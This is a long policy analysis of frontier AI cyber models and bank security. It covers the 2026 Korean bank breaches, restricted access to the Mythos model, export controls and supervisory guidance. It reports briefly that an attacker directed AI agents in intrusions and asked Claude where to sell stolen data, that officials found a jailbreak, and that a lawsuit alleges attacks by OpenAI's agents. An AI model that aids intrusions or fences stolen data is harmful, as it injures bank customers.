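The real attacks closest to these scenarios began in South Korea at the end of September 2026. Shinhan Bank reported on 1 October that an attack had exposed the data of about 25,000 customers, and other firms soon reported breaches. By 3 November the country's Financial Services Commission (FSC) had counted 40 incidents at 37 firms, according to The Korea Times' *Over 470,000 pieces of personal data leaked from 37 financial firms* (2026). Four of the firms were commercial banks and five were savings banks. The thieves took about 1 billion won ($745,000) from the firms and no money from their customers.

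CrowdStrike published its findings on 7 October, after discovering servers the attacker had used that still held configuration files and records of AI sessions. The attacker found flaws and broke in using ARTEX, an open-source AI agent from China that looks for weaknesses in networks. ARTEX needs an outside model to direct it, and Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese Hacker Deployed AI in Campaign Against South Korean Banks* reports that the attacker mainly used DeepSeek v4.1-flash for this. The attacker also used two other models through Anthropic's Claude Code and asked Claude where to sell stolen Korean data.

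Some of what people say about these attacks rests on much better evidence than the rest:

| Claim | Basis | How firm it is |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers entered systems at 37 firms and took about 473,000 records | Firms' reports, counted by the FSC | Established, though later checks may change the total |
| The attacker CrowdStrike studied used ARTEX and several AI models | Files on the attacker's servers | Well supported for those break-ins |
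| That attacker speaks Chinese and wanted money | CrowdStrike's reading of the tools and prompts | Attributed, with "moderate confidence" |
| The same attacker was behind all 40 incidents | None published | Open |
| The break-ins would have failed without AI | None published | Open |

Korean investigators also detected North Korean internet addresses, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Hacks spread from banks to brokerage, asset manager and crypto exchange*. This may mean there was more than one attacker, but attackers often route their traffic through other countries.

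Reports disagree even about the type of data stolen. The Korea Times reported in November that the stolen records did not include names, national identification numbers or account numbers. Yeni Şafak's *Finans şirketlerine siber saldırı* quotes an FSC statement that the records included all three, but not passwords. The Turkish version is probably right, because the regulator had said in October that the exposed data included names and identification numbers.

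The attacks support parts of both arguments. CrowdStrike concluded that AI tools had let one person carry out several intrusions in a short time, which is the increase in scale that worries the ESRB. The models that directed ARTEX were not the ones that finished AISI's ranges, so attackers apparently don't need the best models to break into financial firms.

But weak defences may have made the attacks easier. The FSC had 555 financial firms checked and found deficiencies at 130, including missing patches, unsupported systems and a lack of round-the-clock monitoring (The Korea Times' *AI-driven cyberattacks hit 16 financial firms, expose 100,000 records* (2026)). The firms rated their own defences, so the true number could be higher. The FSC's figures don't show whether these deficiencies let the attackers in. If they did, firms could have prevented the break-ins by meeting existing expectations,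 as the ECB would argue.

The attackers also did not reach the banks' core networks. At one bank they entered a service that let loan brokers check on applications, and at another a system that supported employees' work on their phones. The attacks so far look most like the ESRB's mildest scenario, though they have caused much smaller losses.

The cyberattacks may still have affected confidence. The Korea Times' *Banks race to ramp up AI defenses as deposits fall after cyberattacks* (2026) reports that demand deposits at the five largest banks fell by 3%, from 675.5 trillion won to 655.4 trillion, in the 11 days after 30 September. The total doesn't show why customers moved their money. Two of the five banks had reported no breach, so regulators could compare withdrawals at those two with withdrawals at the other three.

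Other figures suggest that some of the growth in attacks began before Mythos. CrowdStrike (2026) reported in May that intrusions at financial institutions in which a person actively controls the attack had risen by 43% over two years. Attackers often got in through trusted accounts and online business software. In its later *Threat Hunting Report*, CrowdStrike (2026) found twice as many intrusions through deceptive phone calls in the first half of 2026 as in the previous six months. CrowdStrike sells protection against these attacks, so it has a commercial interest in the figures. But if they are roughly right, a bank could patch every software flaw within an hour and still lose data because an employee gave a caller access.

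### What defenders gain

Attackers benefit from frontier AI models sooner, but the ESRB expects the models to help defenders more in the long run, as it says earlier technologies did.

AISI's *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence* describes work with the NCSC on using AI to strengthen systems before an attack, detect and investigate intrusions, and automate the response. In Korea, Woori Bank already uses an AI tool that generates attack scenarios and tries them on the bank's systems, while NH NongHyup plans to introduce its own AI system for simulated attacks only in the second half of 2027.

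More testing of this kind could make the patch queue longer at first, because it finds more flaws. AI would help more if it also sped up the testing of patches. In the earlier example, a bank that used AI to raise its capacity from 25 to 45 patches a week would cut its backlog of 120 by 5 a week and clear it in 24 weeks. That is an improvement, but attackers would still have almost half a year to use the remaining flaws.

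AI can also shorten investigations. The brokerage Daishin Securities noticed unusual access to a server on 17 October, then spent 10 days going through more than 60,000 signals disguised as normal traffic before it confirmed a leak. If a model had sorted those signals in an hour, the firm could have warned its 38,490 affected customers more than a week earlier.

If attackers and defenders have equally good tools for finding flaws, attackers will look for other ways in. A commentary published by RUSI, a British defence think tank, suggests that the advantage would shift to areas where people still add something, such as specialist skills and insiders who help attackers. Banks would then gain less from better patching than the models' ability to find flaws suggests.

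### Measurements that would settle the dispute

The most useful measurement would compare, for each critical flaw, the time from the patch's release to the first attack with the time banks took to install the patch safely. If most well-run banks install patches before the first attack, the ECB's demand for faster work is probably enough. If attackers regularly strike before even the fastest banks have finished, the authorities will need other measures, such as shared testing or ways to isolate vulnerable systems immediately.

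Laboratories can measure part of this. ExploitBench tests whether a model can turn a known vulnerability into a working exploit. AISI and its American counterpart used it to assess a Chinese model in NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). If they also published how long each exploit took, supervisors could compare those times with banks' patching records.

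Supervisors would also need to know how many critical patches each bank receives and tests in a week. The ECB could ask for both numbers when it follows up on its banks' action plans. A growing backlog at most banks would strengthen the case for the ESRB's mechanism, and a stable one would weaken it. Incident reports could show how attackers got in. If most of them used stolen passwords or deceptive phone calls, faster patching would address only a small part of the threat.

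AISI could make its ranges more informative by adding a human security team and recording how often the team stops the model. It already plans to start future runs of Zero Energy both outside and inside the network, which will show whether the models can get in without the router error. It could also run a test in which the defenders have a model as good as the attacker's.

None of this would directly measure the ESRB's greatest concern, that many institutions could lose critical services at the same time. Authorities could count how many firms lose an important service on the same day from the same cause, but such days are so rare that several years without one would not prove the danger was small.

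## Who gets access to the models and the warnings

In April 2026 the UK's AISI could run Mythos Preview against its simulated networks, but British banks could not run it against their own systems. Anthropic, and later the US government, limited access to the strongest models because criminals could use them to break into banks. The limits help protect every bank, including those without access. But banks without access have to prepare for attacks they can't test on their own systems, while some of their competitors can.

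How much access matters to a bank depends on the software. If someone with access finds a flaw in Windows, Microsoft writes a patch and every bank can install it. But nobody outside a bank is likely to look for flaws in a payments program that its own engineers wrote in 1998, or in the way they later connected that program to the bank's website. To look for those flaws with a frontier model, the bank needs access to the model itself or a supplier that has it.

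### What Anthropic promised British and European banks

American banks got Anthropic's Mythos model first. By 21 April, JPMorganChase was the only bank that Anthropic had publicly named as a participant. Antena 3's *Băncile europene ar putea primi acces la Mythos, modelul AI al Anthropic* cited an unnamed source who said Bank of America had also taken part from the start. Investor.bg's *ЕЦБ проучва AI модела Mythos на Anthropic заедно с ръководителите на банките*, relaying Bloomberg, reported on 16 April that Goldman Sachs and the American authorities also had access.

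That same day, Pip White, who runs Anthropic's business in Britain, Ireland and northern Europe, said on television that some British financial institutions would get the model the following week. Antena 3's unnamed sources expected European banks to have it within days or weeks. Joachim Nagel, president of Germany's central bank, wanted every institution to have access so that competition would stay fair.

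British banks still lacked access to Anthropic's Mythos model at the end of May. Andrew Bailey of the Bank of England told Bloomberg TV that Anthropic was willing to share it on a trial basis, but this had been "somewhat caught up in the process with the US administration" (iTnews' *UK banks still lack access to Mythos AI model*).

Around the start of June, OpenAI offered nine major British banks its own cyber security model, GPT-5.5 Cyber, according to Greenberg's *OpenAI Releases Cyber Model to UK Banks*. AISI had tested both GPT-5.5 Cyber and Mythos and found "a similar level of performance", Retail Banker International reports. If that is right, keeping Mythos from those nine banks did little for security, because they could get a similar model from a competitor. Bailey said he couldn't explain why the American process differed between companies. Anthropic's legal dispute with the Pentagon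 at the time may have contributed, but nobody has shown that it did.

### Eighteen days of export controls

On 12 June the US Commerce Department reportedly imposed export controls on two newer Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Harris and Cho report in *US Federal Government And Anthropic*, an analysis written for Congress, that the department lifted them on 30 June. The government imposed the controls after officials found a jailbreak, according to Minval Politika's *Anthropic отказала Британии в доступе к новой ИИ-модели*, which retells a Financial Times story.

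The ESRB writes that the controls allowed only US nationals to have access. To comply, Anthropic suspended the models for all its customers, so American banks that used them lost access too. The ESRB doesn't explain why Anthropic suspended everyone, but the company may have been unable to tell which of a customer's employees were American.

Two weeks later, on 26 June, the government allowed Anthropic to release Mythos 5 to some "trusted partners", according to a Commerce Department letter that Reuters saw (CNA, *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos to 'trusted partners'*, 2026). An unnamed source said more than 100 companies and institutions would get it (The Business Times, *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos AI to ‘trusted’ US organizations*, 2026).

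The ESRB writes that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI at first offered its cyber model to EU institutions. The companies later gave some of them access, but not in every member state, and Anthropic withdrew its latest models soon afterwards. A bank that had started to rely on Mythos 5 to search its systems would have lost it overnight. Banks already knew that a supplier might fail or raise its prices, but they now also had to plan for a foreign government switching off a defensive tool.

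The end of the controls did not fully restore Europe's access to the models. Christine Lagarde, who heads both the ECB and the ESRB, said around the start of October that Europe had regained access to the general-use model within weeks. The other model was still available only to organisations that the US administration had vetted (The Brussels Times' *Europe's banks bet on AI, but regulators warn of mounting risks*).

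In Britain, access depended largely on who owned the bank. Harriet Rees, chief information officer of Starling Bank and the Treasury's "AI champion" for financial services, said in July that very few banks in Britain had Mythos, mainly the British arms of American lenders (Seers, in *UK banks' lack of Mythos access a wake-up call*). The unnamed head of one of the largest British banks said that big lenders had no date for getting it. Anthropic told Reuters that it had begun to give Mythos 5 to organisations outside the United States, but did not name any.

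### When the testers are shut out too

On 1 September Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to a limited number of vetted organisations. All of them were in the United States, and the company gave no date for wider access, according to Dünya's *Anthropic İngiltere’ye kapıyı kapattı*. According to a Financial Times report cited in ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, it was the first Anthropic model that AISI could not test before release, although similar American organisations could.

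According to an unnamed government source cited by Minval Politika, some British officials suspected that the US administration had asked Anthropic to keep the model from AISI. Nobody has confirmed this, and Anthropic declined to comment. OpenAI had let AISI test GPT-6 Astra before its release, so at least one American developer was still cooperating.

This exclusion could matter more to a small bank than its own lack of access. Such a bank would probably struggle to use Mythos well, but it benefits when a public body tests a model and tells everyone what it can do. On 15 April, eight days after Anthropic's announcement, two British ministers told businesses in an open letter that Mythos was "substantially more capable at cyber offence" than any model AISI had tested before (CNA's *ECB to quiz bankers about risks of Anthropic's new AI model*). A small building society could read that warning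 without access to the model. When Mythos 5.1 was released, ministers could not have given a similar warning based on AISI's own tests.

Euro area supervisors had less information in April, and few, if any, of them appear to have used Mythos. According to one unnamed source in CNA's report, ECB supervisors were gathering information about the model to ask banks how prepared they were. Investor.bg, also citing unnamed sources, reports that the ECB planned a call that week with the banks' chief risk officers. Some European bankers and officials hoped to learn about the model informally at the International Monetary Fund's spring meetings.

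### The security case for keeping the circle small

Developers restrict these models because more users mean more ways for attackers to gain access. Suppose each organisation with access has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of letting a criminal use the model, for instance through a stolen password. If these lapses are independent, the yearly chance of at least one is about 5% with 50 organisations, 18% with 200 and more than 99% with 5,000. The 1 in 1,000 figure is invented, but the example shows why giving the model to every bank, as Nagel wanted, might not be very different from publishing it.

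The comparison is a little unfair to Nagel. A thief with a bank's password doesn't have the model itself, and the developer can cut the account off once it notices, but a few hours of access might be enough to find a serious flaw.

European officials accept much of this reasoning. Lagarde praised Anthropic in April for holding the model back while people worked out safeguards. In its June warning, the ESRB says attackers will probably obtain comparable models eventually, through leaks, theft, their own development or open release. George Osborne, the former chancellor who now works for OpenAI, said such tools "need to be in the hands of the right people."

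This is a good reason to limit how many organisations have the model, but it doesn't explain why nationality should decide which ones. A large bank in Frankfurt is not obviously more careless with passwords than one in New York. A jailbreak would work for an American criminal as well as a foreign one, though American courts could reach the American more easily.

Governments have other reasons to favour their own organisations. A model that can break into a bank's systems can also break into a ministry's, and the ESRB thinks the United States or another country could permanently classify such models as dual-use technology, with both civilian and military uses. Governments once controlled exports of encryption for similar reasons. The ESRB also fears that a government could use access as leverage over Europe. Minval Politika reported that the European Commission responded to the June controls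 by calling security a shared problem and saying that such measures should not discriminate against partners.

Restricting access also becomes less useful with time. Anthropic estimated in June that many other developers would catch up within a year. Access helps a bank most before then, because the bank can find its own flaws before attackers have a model as good.

### Why the ESRB fears for the single market

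The ESRB argues in its warning that the EU needs "adequate and proportionate access" to new frontier models across the different parts of the financial sector. It says the EU's single market in finance would become more fragmented and less liquid if only certain kinds of institution or selected countries could use the models.

It doesn't explain how, but suppose a bank in Paris can search its systems with Mythos and a similar bank in Ljubljana can't. A company with €50 million on deposit in Ljubljana might move it to Paris because it seems safer there. Other banks might charge the Slovenian bank more for loans, or lend to it for shorter periods. If the same happened across several countries, money would collect in the countries with access, and a bank's location would matter more than how well it was run. The ESRB's July analysis describes a similar danger for the whole EU, whose funding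 costs could rise if investors came to think its banks were poorly defended.

The argument is plausible, but the ESRB offers no evidence that any of this has begun. Few banks have said publicly whether they have Mythos, and depositors can hardly react to differences they don't know about. A successful attack would probably lead depositors to move much more money than a rumour about which banks have which model.

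If developers had to wait until they could serve all 27 member states, the banks that could have used the model first would stay exposed for longer, and so would everyone who trades with them. The ESRB doesn't propose this. It might make sense for developers to start with the payment and settlement systems that banks in many countries share, because every bank connected to them would benefit, wherever it was based.

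A separate problem is that small banks have fewer engineers to check what a model finds. Suppose it finds 2,000 possible flaws in a bank's software and each takes an hour to check. A large bank could assign 50 engineers and finish in a week. A small bank with two engineers would need about six months of their full-time work. Equal access could therefore leave the small bank further behind. It might even end up worse off if an attacker stole its list of unfixed flaws.

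A small bank may do better to rely on a supplier. The ECB said in November that large outside providers often have "privileged access" to the most capable models and know how to use them, according to Channel NewsAsia. It added that these companies tend to be based outside the EU. A bank that relies on them for protection therefore replaces one kind of dependence with another. According to EconoTimes' *ECB says AI could give cyberattackers an advantage over banks* (2026), the ECB said in the same publication that even banks with strong cyber security face risks from unequal access.

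Britain has looked for ways to rely less on American companies. Rees wants the country to build its own models and, in the meantime, to form relationships with developers in countries such as France and China. "We don't have two years here," she told Reuters. Her advice would be awkward for a British bank with an American subsidiary, because US supervisors have been asking banks whether they use Chinese-developed technology.

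Rohit Dhawan, the other AI champion and head of AI at Lloyds Banking Group, suggested that Britain could designate AI companies as critical third parties, as it has with cloud providers. Designation would let regulators examine how reliable a model's service is, but not order an American company to supply a British bank in violation of American export law.

### How the Financial Stability Board came into it

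By 20 April, the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which Bailey chairs, had started gathering information on Mythos from its members to share among regulators and central bankers (Claims Journal's *Global Financial Watchdog to Share Insights on Anthropic’s Mythos* (2026)). Tiff Macklem of the Bank of Canada, who heads the FSB's risk-monitoring committee, said officials still had "work to do" to judge how serious the risk from Mythos was compared with others, such as private credit.

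Members could share only the information they had, and many must have had little, so Bailey asked Anthropic to brief them. On 18 May Reuters, citing a Financial Times report based on unnamed sources, said the company would soon brief finance ministries and central banks on Mythos and the weaknesses the model had found in the financial system. An FSB spokesperson said only that the board "welcomes engagement with Anthropic and other firms", which doesn't confirm that the briefing took place. The FSB's August press release on frontier AI doesn't mention one.

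A joint briefing through the FSB would have let officials from Indonesia or South Africa ask Anthropic the same questions as the Bank of England. Until then, a central bank that wanted to question the company needed its own contacts there, which the Bank of England could arrange more easily than most. Officials at the briefing would still have had to rely on the company's account of what the model could do, because they couldn't test it there.

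Bailey then appealed to governments. In his Mansion House speech on 14 July, he again called on the United States to be more cooperative about frontier AI, arguing that "no country can seal itself off" from systems that cross borders. In his letter to the G20, which the FSB (2026) published on 31 August, he called on countries to support "safe and responsible model release and deployment" as a priority. This request is broader than his earlier ones to financial firms because it concerns what developers release and to whom.

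The letter did not commit anyone to action. The FSB said it was looking at what steps it could take "within its mandate and expertise", but its mandate covers finance, so it can't license exports or require a developer to give a bank access to a model. The finance ministers who received the letter could press their own governments to do so, though in the United States the Commerce Department had made the decision. The FSB was also planning a report on sound practices for firms that adopt AI, according to City AM's *Andrew Bailey steers push for Anthropic to meet global watchdog over Mythos*.

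### The IMF, the G7, the Basel Committee and Canada

According to Khaleej Times, the International Monetary Fund, which lends to governments and assesses their economies, also warned on 13 October that a major cyber attack on a critical service or institution could undermine confidence. It urged policymakers to build up cyber security capacity, though governments did not have to follow this advice.

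Two texts published before Mythos address some of the same issues. In 2021 the Basel Committee, which sets international standards for bank supervision, published principles on keeping a bank's critical operations running through disruption, including cyber attacks. Its members agreed on the principles, which bind a bank only where national authorities put them into their own rules or supervision. In 2025 the G7's Cyber Expert Group, which advises finance ministers and central bank governors, published a statement on AI and cyber security that set no regulatory expectations.

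Canadian officials confirmed more about what they had done than American officials did. The Bank of Canada confirmed the 10 April meeting only in general terms, but a finance ministry spokesperson said that the participants discussed Mythos, according to CNA. Outsiders have to rely on unnamed sources for what was discussed at the American meeting three days earlier. When the FSB began its own work, Macklem could also draw on what Canada's banks had told his staff.

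### What a bank can get without Mythos

A bank without access can still benefit from other people's work, though no single arrangement covers everything:

| What is available | Who can get it | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Patches for common software | Everyone who uses the software | Flaws in a bank's own programs |
| AISI's published test results | Anyone | Models that AISI has not been able to test |
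| Guidance from the British industry group CMORG | Any firm | Any chance to try a model |
| GPT-5.5 Cyber | The nine British banks to which OpenAI offered it, and others it approves | Most small firms |
| A supplier that has a restricted model | The supplier's customers | Systems that the supplier does not run or test |

The ESRB also suggests that financial firms could extend the joint schemes they already run for cyber defence to frontier models. This would suit banks that share a technology provider, as most German savings banks do. The provider could search the shared system once, with one team of specialists, and tell each bank which flaws it had found and fixed. In the earlier example, a scheme that served 400 banks through one provider would give one more organisation access to the model instead of 400, so the chance of a leak would rise very little. Developers and the US government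 might find that easier to approve.

If the provider told 400 banks about a flaw before a patch was ready, an attacker would need only one careless recipient to learn of it. The provider could first tell the banks how to protect themselves, for example by closing a connection, and share the technical details once they could install the patch.

Supervisors face a similar problem, because a list of the unfixed flaws that affect several of their banks would be useful to them, but keeping it in their files would create a very valuable target for an attacker. They could instead ask developers for less sensitive information, such as how many serious flaws remain open in each widely used product and for how long. With those figures, a supervisor could see where its banks might all be exposed at once and ask the software's maker why the patches were taking so long.

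## Whether expectations without new rules change what firms do

Supervisors depend on banks to fix flaws, even when they know exactly which ones are open. Since April 2026 the authorities have mostly told banks what they expect and left the rules unchanged. They argue that this is enough because their statements interpret duties that already bind every firm. Critics reply that firms can't tell advice from obligation, so a cautious bank may spend heavily on something optional while a careless one ignores something it has to do.

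People who read such documents professionally disagree about how binding they are. In a client briefing on Mondaq, lawyers wrote that the largest euro area banks "are required" to send the ECB an action plan. The Greek site InfoCom reported that the ECB planned no sanctions for banks that didn't comply, though it could use the plans to intervene where it found gaps. RegTech Analyst titled its article on the British statement of May *Bank, FCA and Treasury set out AI resilience rules*, although the three authorities made no rules in that statement.

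Andrew Bailey defended the British approach on 7 July, the day of the ECB's letter. He called the ECB's warning "sensible" but said of the Bank of England's own work, "It's not about issuing edicts," according to CNA's *ECB tells banks to bolster AI cyber defences*. He wanted banks and supervisors to meet and share what they knew about vulnerabilities. The same day, Michelle Bowman of the Federal Reserve favoured "a lighter supervisory and regulatory touch" for lower-risk uses of AI.

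### From an expectation to a fine

Suppose a supervisor writes that banks should patch critical flaws faster, and one bank still takes three weeks. An examiner who notices has to decide whether taking three weeks breaks a rule or is unsafe for this bank. If either is true, the examiner can make a formal finding, usually confidential, that requires the bank to fix the problem by a certain date. If the bank misses the date, the supervisor can issue a binding order. The supervisor may also stop the bank from launching new online services until the work is done, or make it hold more capital, which makes delay expensive. A fine usually comes last, for breaking the order or the original rule.

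A supervisor's expectation has the most influence at the start, because examiners use it to decide what to look for. If a case reaches court, the supervisor has to rely on a rule or an order.

The ECB has gone through these steps with climate risk. It published its expectations in 2020 and later ordered the Spanish bank ABANCA to assess its exposure by a set date. ABANCA missed the deadline, and in November 2025 the ECB imposed penalty payments of €187,650. The expectations led to a penalty, but it took five years and the amount was small for a bank.

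After a disaster, supervisors can skip most of the steps. The British bank TSB locked many customers out of their accounts when it moved to a new computer system in April 2018. The FCA and the PRA fined it £48.65 million in December 2022 under existing rules.

Published warnings make such cases easier to win. The law firm Thomsons explains that cyber security standards in Australia depend partly on what a firm knew or ought to have known. A bank that two regulators have warned about frontier AI can't say after an attack that the threat was unforeseeable, or that its controls from before 2026 were reasonable. Shah made a similar argument about the private American meeting. A written policy isn't much of a defence either. Australian Clinical Labs, a pathology company, had to pay 5.8 million Australian dollars in a case where its policies cited security standards it had never put into practice.

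The prospect of such a case may motivate directors more than an examiner's finding does. But it only motivates directors who think an attack on their own bank is likely to succeed.

### What guidance can compel

The United States has the clearest rules on whether guidance is binding, because banks demanded them. In 2018 the federal agencies said that their guidance was not binding. The American Bankers Association and the Bank Policy Institute then petitioned them to put this in a regulation that would bind future officials. In 2021 the agencies granted much of the request, according to ABA Banking Journal's *Fed Issues Final Rules Clarifying Role of Supervisory Guidance* (2021).

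Under the Federal Reserve's *Role of Supervisory Guidance* (2021), examiners may not criticise a bank for "non-compliance" with guidance, and the Federal Reserve may not take enforcement action on that basis. But an examiner who criticises a bank for another reason may cite guidance, even in writing, as an example of safe conduct. The Federal Reserve also intends to limit numerical thresholds in guidance and to present any that remain as examples. If it advised banks to patch within days or hours, as CMORG did in Britain, it would have to make clear that the figure was only an example.

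One opponent of the rule complained that the difference between basing a criticism on guidance and referring to it was hard for "human beings to parse in practice", and feared that examiners would become timid. Another commenter wanted a promise that examiners would not criticise a bank for following an example in the guidance. The Federal Reserve thought its distinction was clear enough. It refused the promise because an example that suits one bank may not suit another, so an American bank can follow the guidance and still face criticism.

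The two associations also wanted formal findings limited to breaches of law and demonstrably unsafe practices. In 2021 the agencies refused, arguing that examiners should catch problems before they became that serious. The OCC and the FDIC have since adopted standards close to what the associations had asked for. An examiner from either agency may now struggle to justify a formal finding about slow patching at a profitable bank that no one has successfully attacked. American supervisors are relying on informal pressure over AI while two of the three agencies have made it harder to follow up with formal findings.

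The American agencies have an option between guidance and an ordinary regulation. Congress lets them set safety and soundness standards as guidelines, which they have issued after public comment. These guidelines can bind banks, and the 2021 rule does not change that. The agencies could add a standard on urgent patches or AI agents to the guidelines.

In Britain, the FCA's published policy is that guidance does not bind firms, and that it will not presume a firm has broken a rule because the firm departed from guidance. Unlike the Federal Reserve, the FCA treats a firm as having complied with a rule if the firm follows guidance on that rule in the circumstances for which the guidance was written. A firm can't be sure of this protection when it follows a document that the FCA says is not guidance, such as its review of how firms were dealing with frontier AI. The FCA's statement that a document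 is not guidance is meant to reassure firms, but it may leave them less certain whether they are complying with the rules.

British supervisors can make an expectation binding on a particular firm by imposing a requirement under the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000. They also know more about firms' plans than Bailey's remark about edicts might suggest. According to the Bank of England's *Operational resilience of the financial sector*, its supervisors review the remediation plans and timelines in firms' resilience self-assessments. A British bank may therefore have given its supervisor dates for much of the work that the ECB asked about in July, but not in a common format or by a common deadline.

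The ECB's letters and guides don't bind banks either. If missing a date in an action plan put a bank in breach of its duties, the ECB could use its 2013 powers to issue a binding decision. If the bank disobeyed, the ECB could impose penalty payments that grow with each day of delay, as it did with ABANCA.

### The American rule on reporting incidents

American banking agencies have replaced cyber security guidance with a rule before. Guidance from 2005 advised banks to tell their regulator "as soon as possible" if someone gained access to sensitive customer information. It did not cover an attack that shut a bank down without exposing such data. Banks also had to report suspicious activity to the government, but generally had 30 days to do so. Regulators relied largely on banks to report serious outages voluntarily.

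The agencies proposed a rule in December 2020 and adopted it in November 2021. Since May 2022, a bank has had to notify its main federal regulator within 36 hours of determining that an incident has seriously disrupted its business or is reasonably likely to. The rule also requires a bank's supplier to tell affected banks as soon as possible if an incident disrupts the supplier's service for four hours or more.

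The rule replaced a vague phrase with a number of hours, covered outages that the guidance had left out, and imposed a duty on companies that the guidance was not mainly written for. Consultation also improved the rule. The original proposal would have required banks to report incidents that they believed in good faith "could" cause serious disruption, which might have overwhelmed regulators with reports of minor incidents.

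This precedent supports the critics where a duty is simple and compliance is easy to check, such as whether a bank reported an incident within 36 hours. It is harder to set a single deadline for patching, because a sensible deadline for a public website may be reckless for the system that settles payments. The rule also only requires banks to report incidents, so its success wouldn't show that a rule can make them harder to attack.

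Banks did not have to comply until 17 months after the rule was proposed, but it gives regulators a count of serious incidents that they can compare from year to year. British firms' reports already give the FCA similar information. More than 40% of the cyber incidents reported in 2025 involved an outside company, according to City AM's *FCA tightens cyber reporting rules as UK firms face rising risk*.

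### What supervisors have measured

The ECB ran a cyber stress test in 2024, before DORA applied and before Anthropic announced Mythos. In the scenario, every preventive measure had failed and an attack had severely damaged the databases of each bank's core systems. All 109 participating banks answered a questionnaire and sent supporting documents. 28 of them also had to carry out a real recovery test, provide evidence that it had worked and receive supervisors on site (ECB, 2024). The ECB chose these 28 to cover different countries and business models.

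The ECB concluded that banks had plans for response and recovery but needed to improve them. It gave each bank its own feedback and used the results in its annual assessment, but did not change the additional capital it advises banks to hold (their Pillar 2 guidance). It did not announce recovery times, so outsiders can't use the test as a numerical baseline, though the ECB may be able to.

Two years later, in her July letter, Claudia Buch was still asking banks to deal with weaknesses that supervisors had found in this test and elsewhere. That suggests some banks, though Buch did not say how many, respond slowly even after a supervisor has shown them their weaknesses.

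The Bank of England's *2025 CBEST thematic* (2025), which covers 13 simulated attacks on firms' live systems, depends less on what firms say about themselves. The testers exploited unpatched systems, weak passwords, and helpdesks that did not properly check who was calling. They recorded 469 successful tactics, about 36 per test, but without the number of failed attempts, this doesn't show how well the firms defended themselves.

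The regulators wrote that the findings "continue to highlight gaps" in basic defences, according to American Banker's *UK cyber tests show banks' struggle with cybersecurity basics*. Professional Security's *Bank of England on cyber defences* reports that Carl Hunt of the consultancy Beyond Blue was struck that many of the problems had lasted for years. These findings are probably the critics' best evidence, because regulators have long told firms to patch their systems and protect passwords, and some of the most important firms still fall short. The findings aren't conclusive, because the tests don't necessarily cover the same firms each year, and a skilled tester will nearly always find something.

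The same publication also gives a reason to be careful with self-assessments. Firms rated how well they gathered and used intelligence about attackers, and their scores exceeded their targets in every area. A supervisor who had seen only those scores would have had a much more favourable view of the firms than the testers did, though the ratings may have been fair, since using intelligence is a different skill from patching.

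The effective practices that British authorities published in October 2025 are based on self-assessments by systemically important firms and market infrastructure, according to A&O Shearman's *UK regulators publish effective practices on cyber response and recovery capabilities* (2025). Firms had backups that nobody could alter and separate facilities that an attacker would be unlikely to reach. Many were testing a switch to a third site or a stand-in service, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *BoE, FCA and PRA joint publication* (2025). Some were considering using their own systems or doing the work by hand if a supplier failed.

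The regulators were collecting good examples, so the document shows that some firms had these practices six months before Mythos, but not how common they were. The ability to rebuild critical applications was already on the list, and a similar ability appeared in the regulators' draft guidance in November 2026. If a survey in 2027 finds that most large banks can rebuild their systems, that result shouldn't be credited entirely to the guidance, because supervisors based their expectations partly on what some banks could already do.

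The FCA's *Cyber Coordination Group insights 2025* has a similar limitation. It summarises discussions in a programme of up to 140 firms, which described what had worked for them and what they found difficult.

Evidence from after the May statement is thinner. In October, an anonymous source told Reuters, in a report carried by Khaleej Times, that British lenders were so far doing a good job of using frontier AI to find vulnerabilities and speed up patching. Another said significant gaps remained at some euro area firms. Neither source gave a patching time, a recovery time or a budget.

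### Enforcement so far

The authorities have not reported any penalty against a financial firm over frontier AI in the letters, reviews and reports describing their work since April. Supervisors usually keep formal findings confidential, so there could be some that outsiders don't know about.

The clearest legal action over frontier AI is against a developer. California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, alleging that it developed and tested highly capable models without adequate safeguards and misled the public about safety. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) describes the case, *People of the State of California v OpenAI Foundation*. It followed several alleged attacks by OpenAI's agents, including the one on the AI platform Hugging Face in July. The court could decide what precautions a developer owes the public, but not whether a bank has to follow its supervisor's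 advice.

The lack of penalties against banks is weak evidence of whether the expectations work, because there would also be none if every bank had complied. Enforcement is also slow. Attackers broke into the Australian broker FIIG Securities in 2023, and it was not penalized until 2026. At that pace, a bank that ignored this year's warnings and was attacked next spring might not be penalized until 2030.

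### Comparing banks that got a letter with banks that did not

A useful test would compare patching times before and after a supervisor's letter, both at banks that received it and at similar banks that did not. With invented figures, the result might look like this:

| Median days to install an urgent patch | Early 2026 | Early 2027 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banks that received the letter | 21 | 9 | 12 days faster |
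| Similar banks that did not | 20 | 12 | 8 days faster |

The banks that received the letter improved by 12 days, but the others improved by 8 days without it, perhaps because they had read the same news about Mythos. The best estimate of the letter's effect is therefore the difference, 4 days.

The euro area suits such a comparison because the ECB directly supervises a bank mainly if its assets exceed €30 billion. A bank with €32 billion therefore received the July letter and a bank with €28 billion generally did not, though the two may otherwise be much alike.

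However, few banks are close to the line. Suppose the improvement typically varies by about six days between banks. With 20 banks in each group, the standard error (the usual size of the error due to chance) would be about 1.9 days, so an effect of 4 days would be just large enough to distinguish from chance. With 10 in each group, the standard error would be about 2.7 days, and the same effect could easily be due to chance.

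Other causes would be hard to rule out. The ECB published its letter, so the smaller banks could read it too, and their national supervisors may have made similar requests. Both would make the letter look less effective than it was. The ECB had also met banks in the spring to hear their views, so some of them probably began work before July. Banks would therefore have to reconstruct a baseline from before April using old records.

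The patches have also changed. A bank that receives twice as many patches may take longer to install each one even though its staff are working harder and fixing more. Supervisors would have to compare similar patches, such as those for critical flaws in systems connected to the internet, and count the days to install them the same way at every bank. They would also need to record outages caused by patches, or a bank could improve its score by skipping tests before installation.

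Recovery would be easier to measure, because supervisors can ask banks to restore the same systems again. The ECB could repeat its 2024 exercise with the 28 banks that carried out the real test, and give it to 28 of the other 81 for the first time. If the first group did much better, practice and individual feedback probably helped more than answering a questionnaire. The comparison would help the ECB decide whether to spend staff time on more letters or more tests, though it would not isolate the effect of the July letter, which went to both groups.

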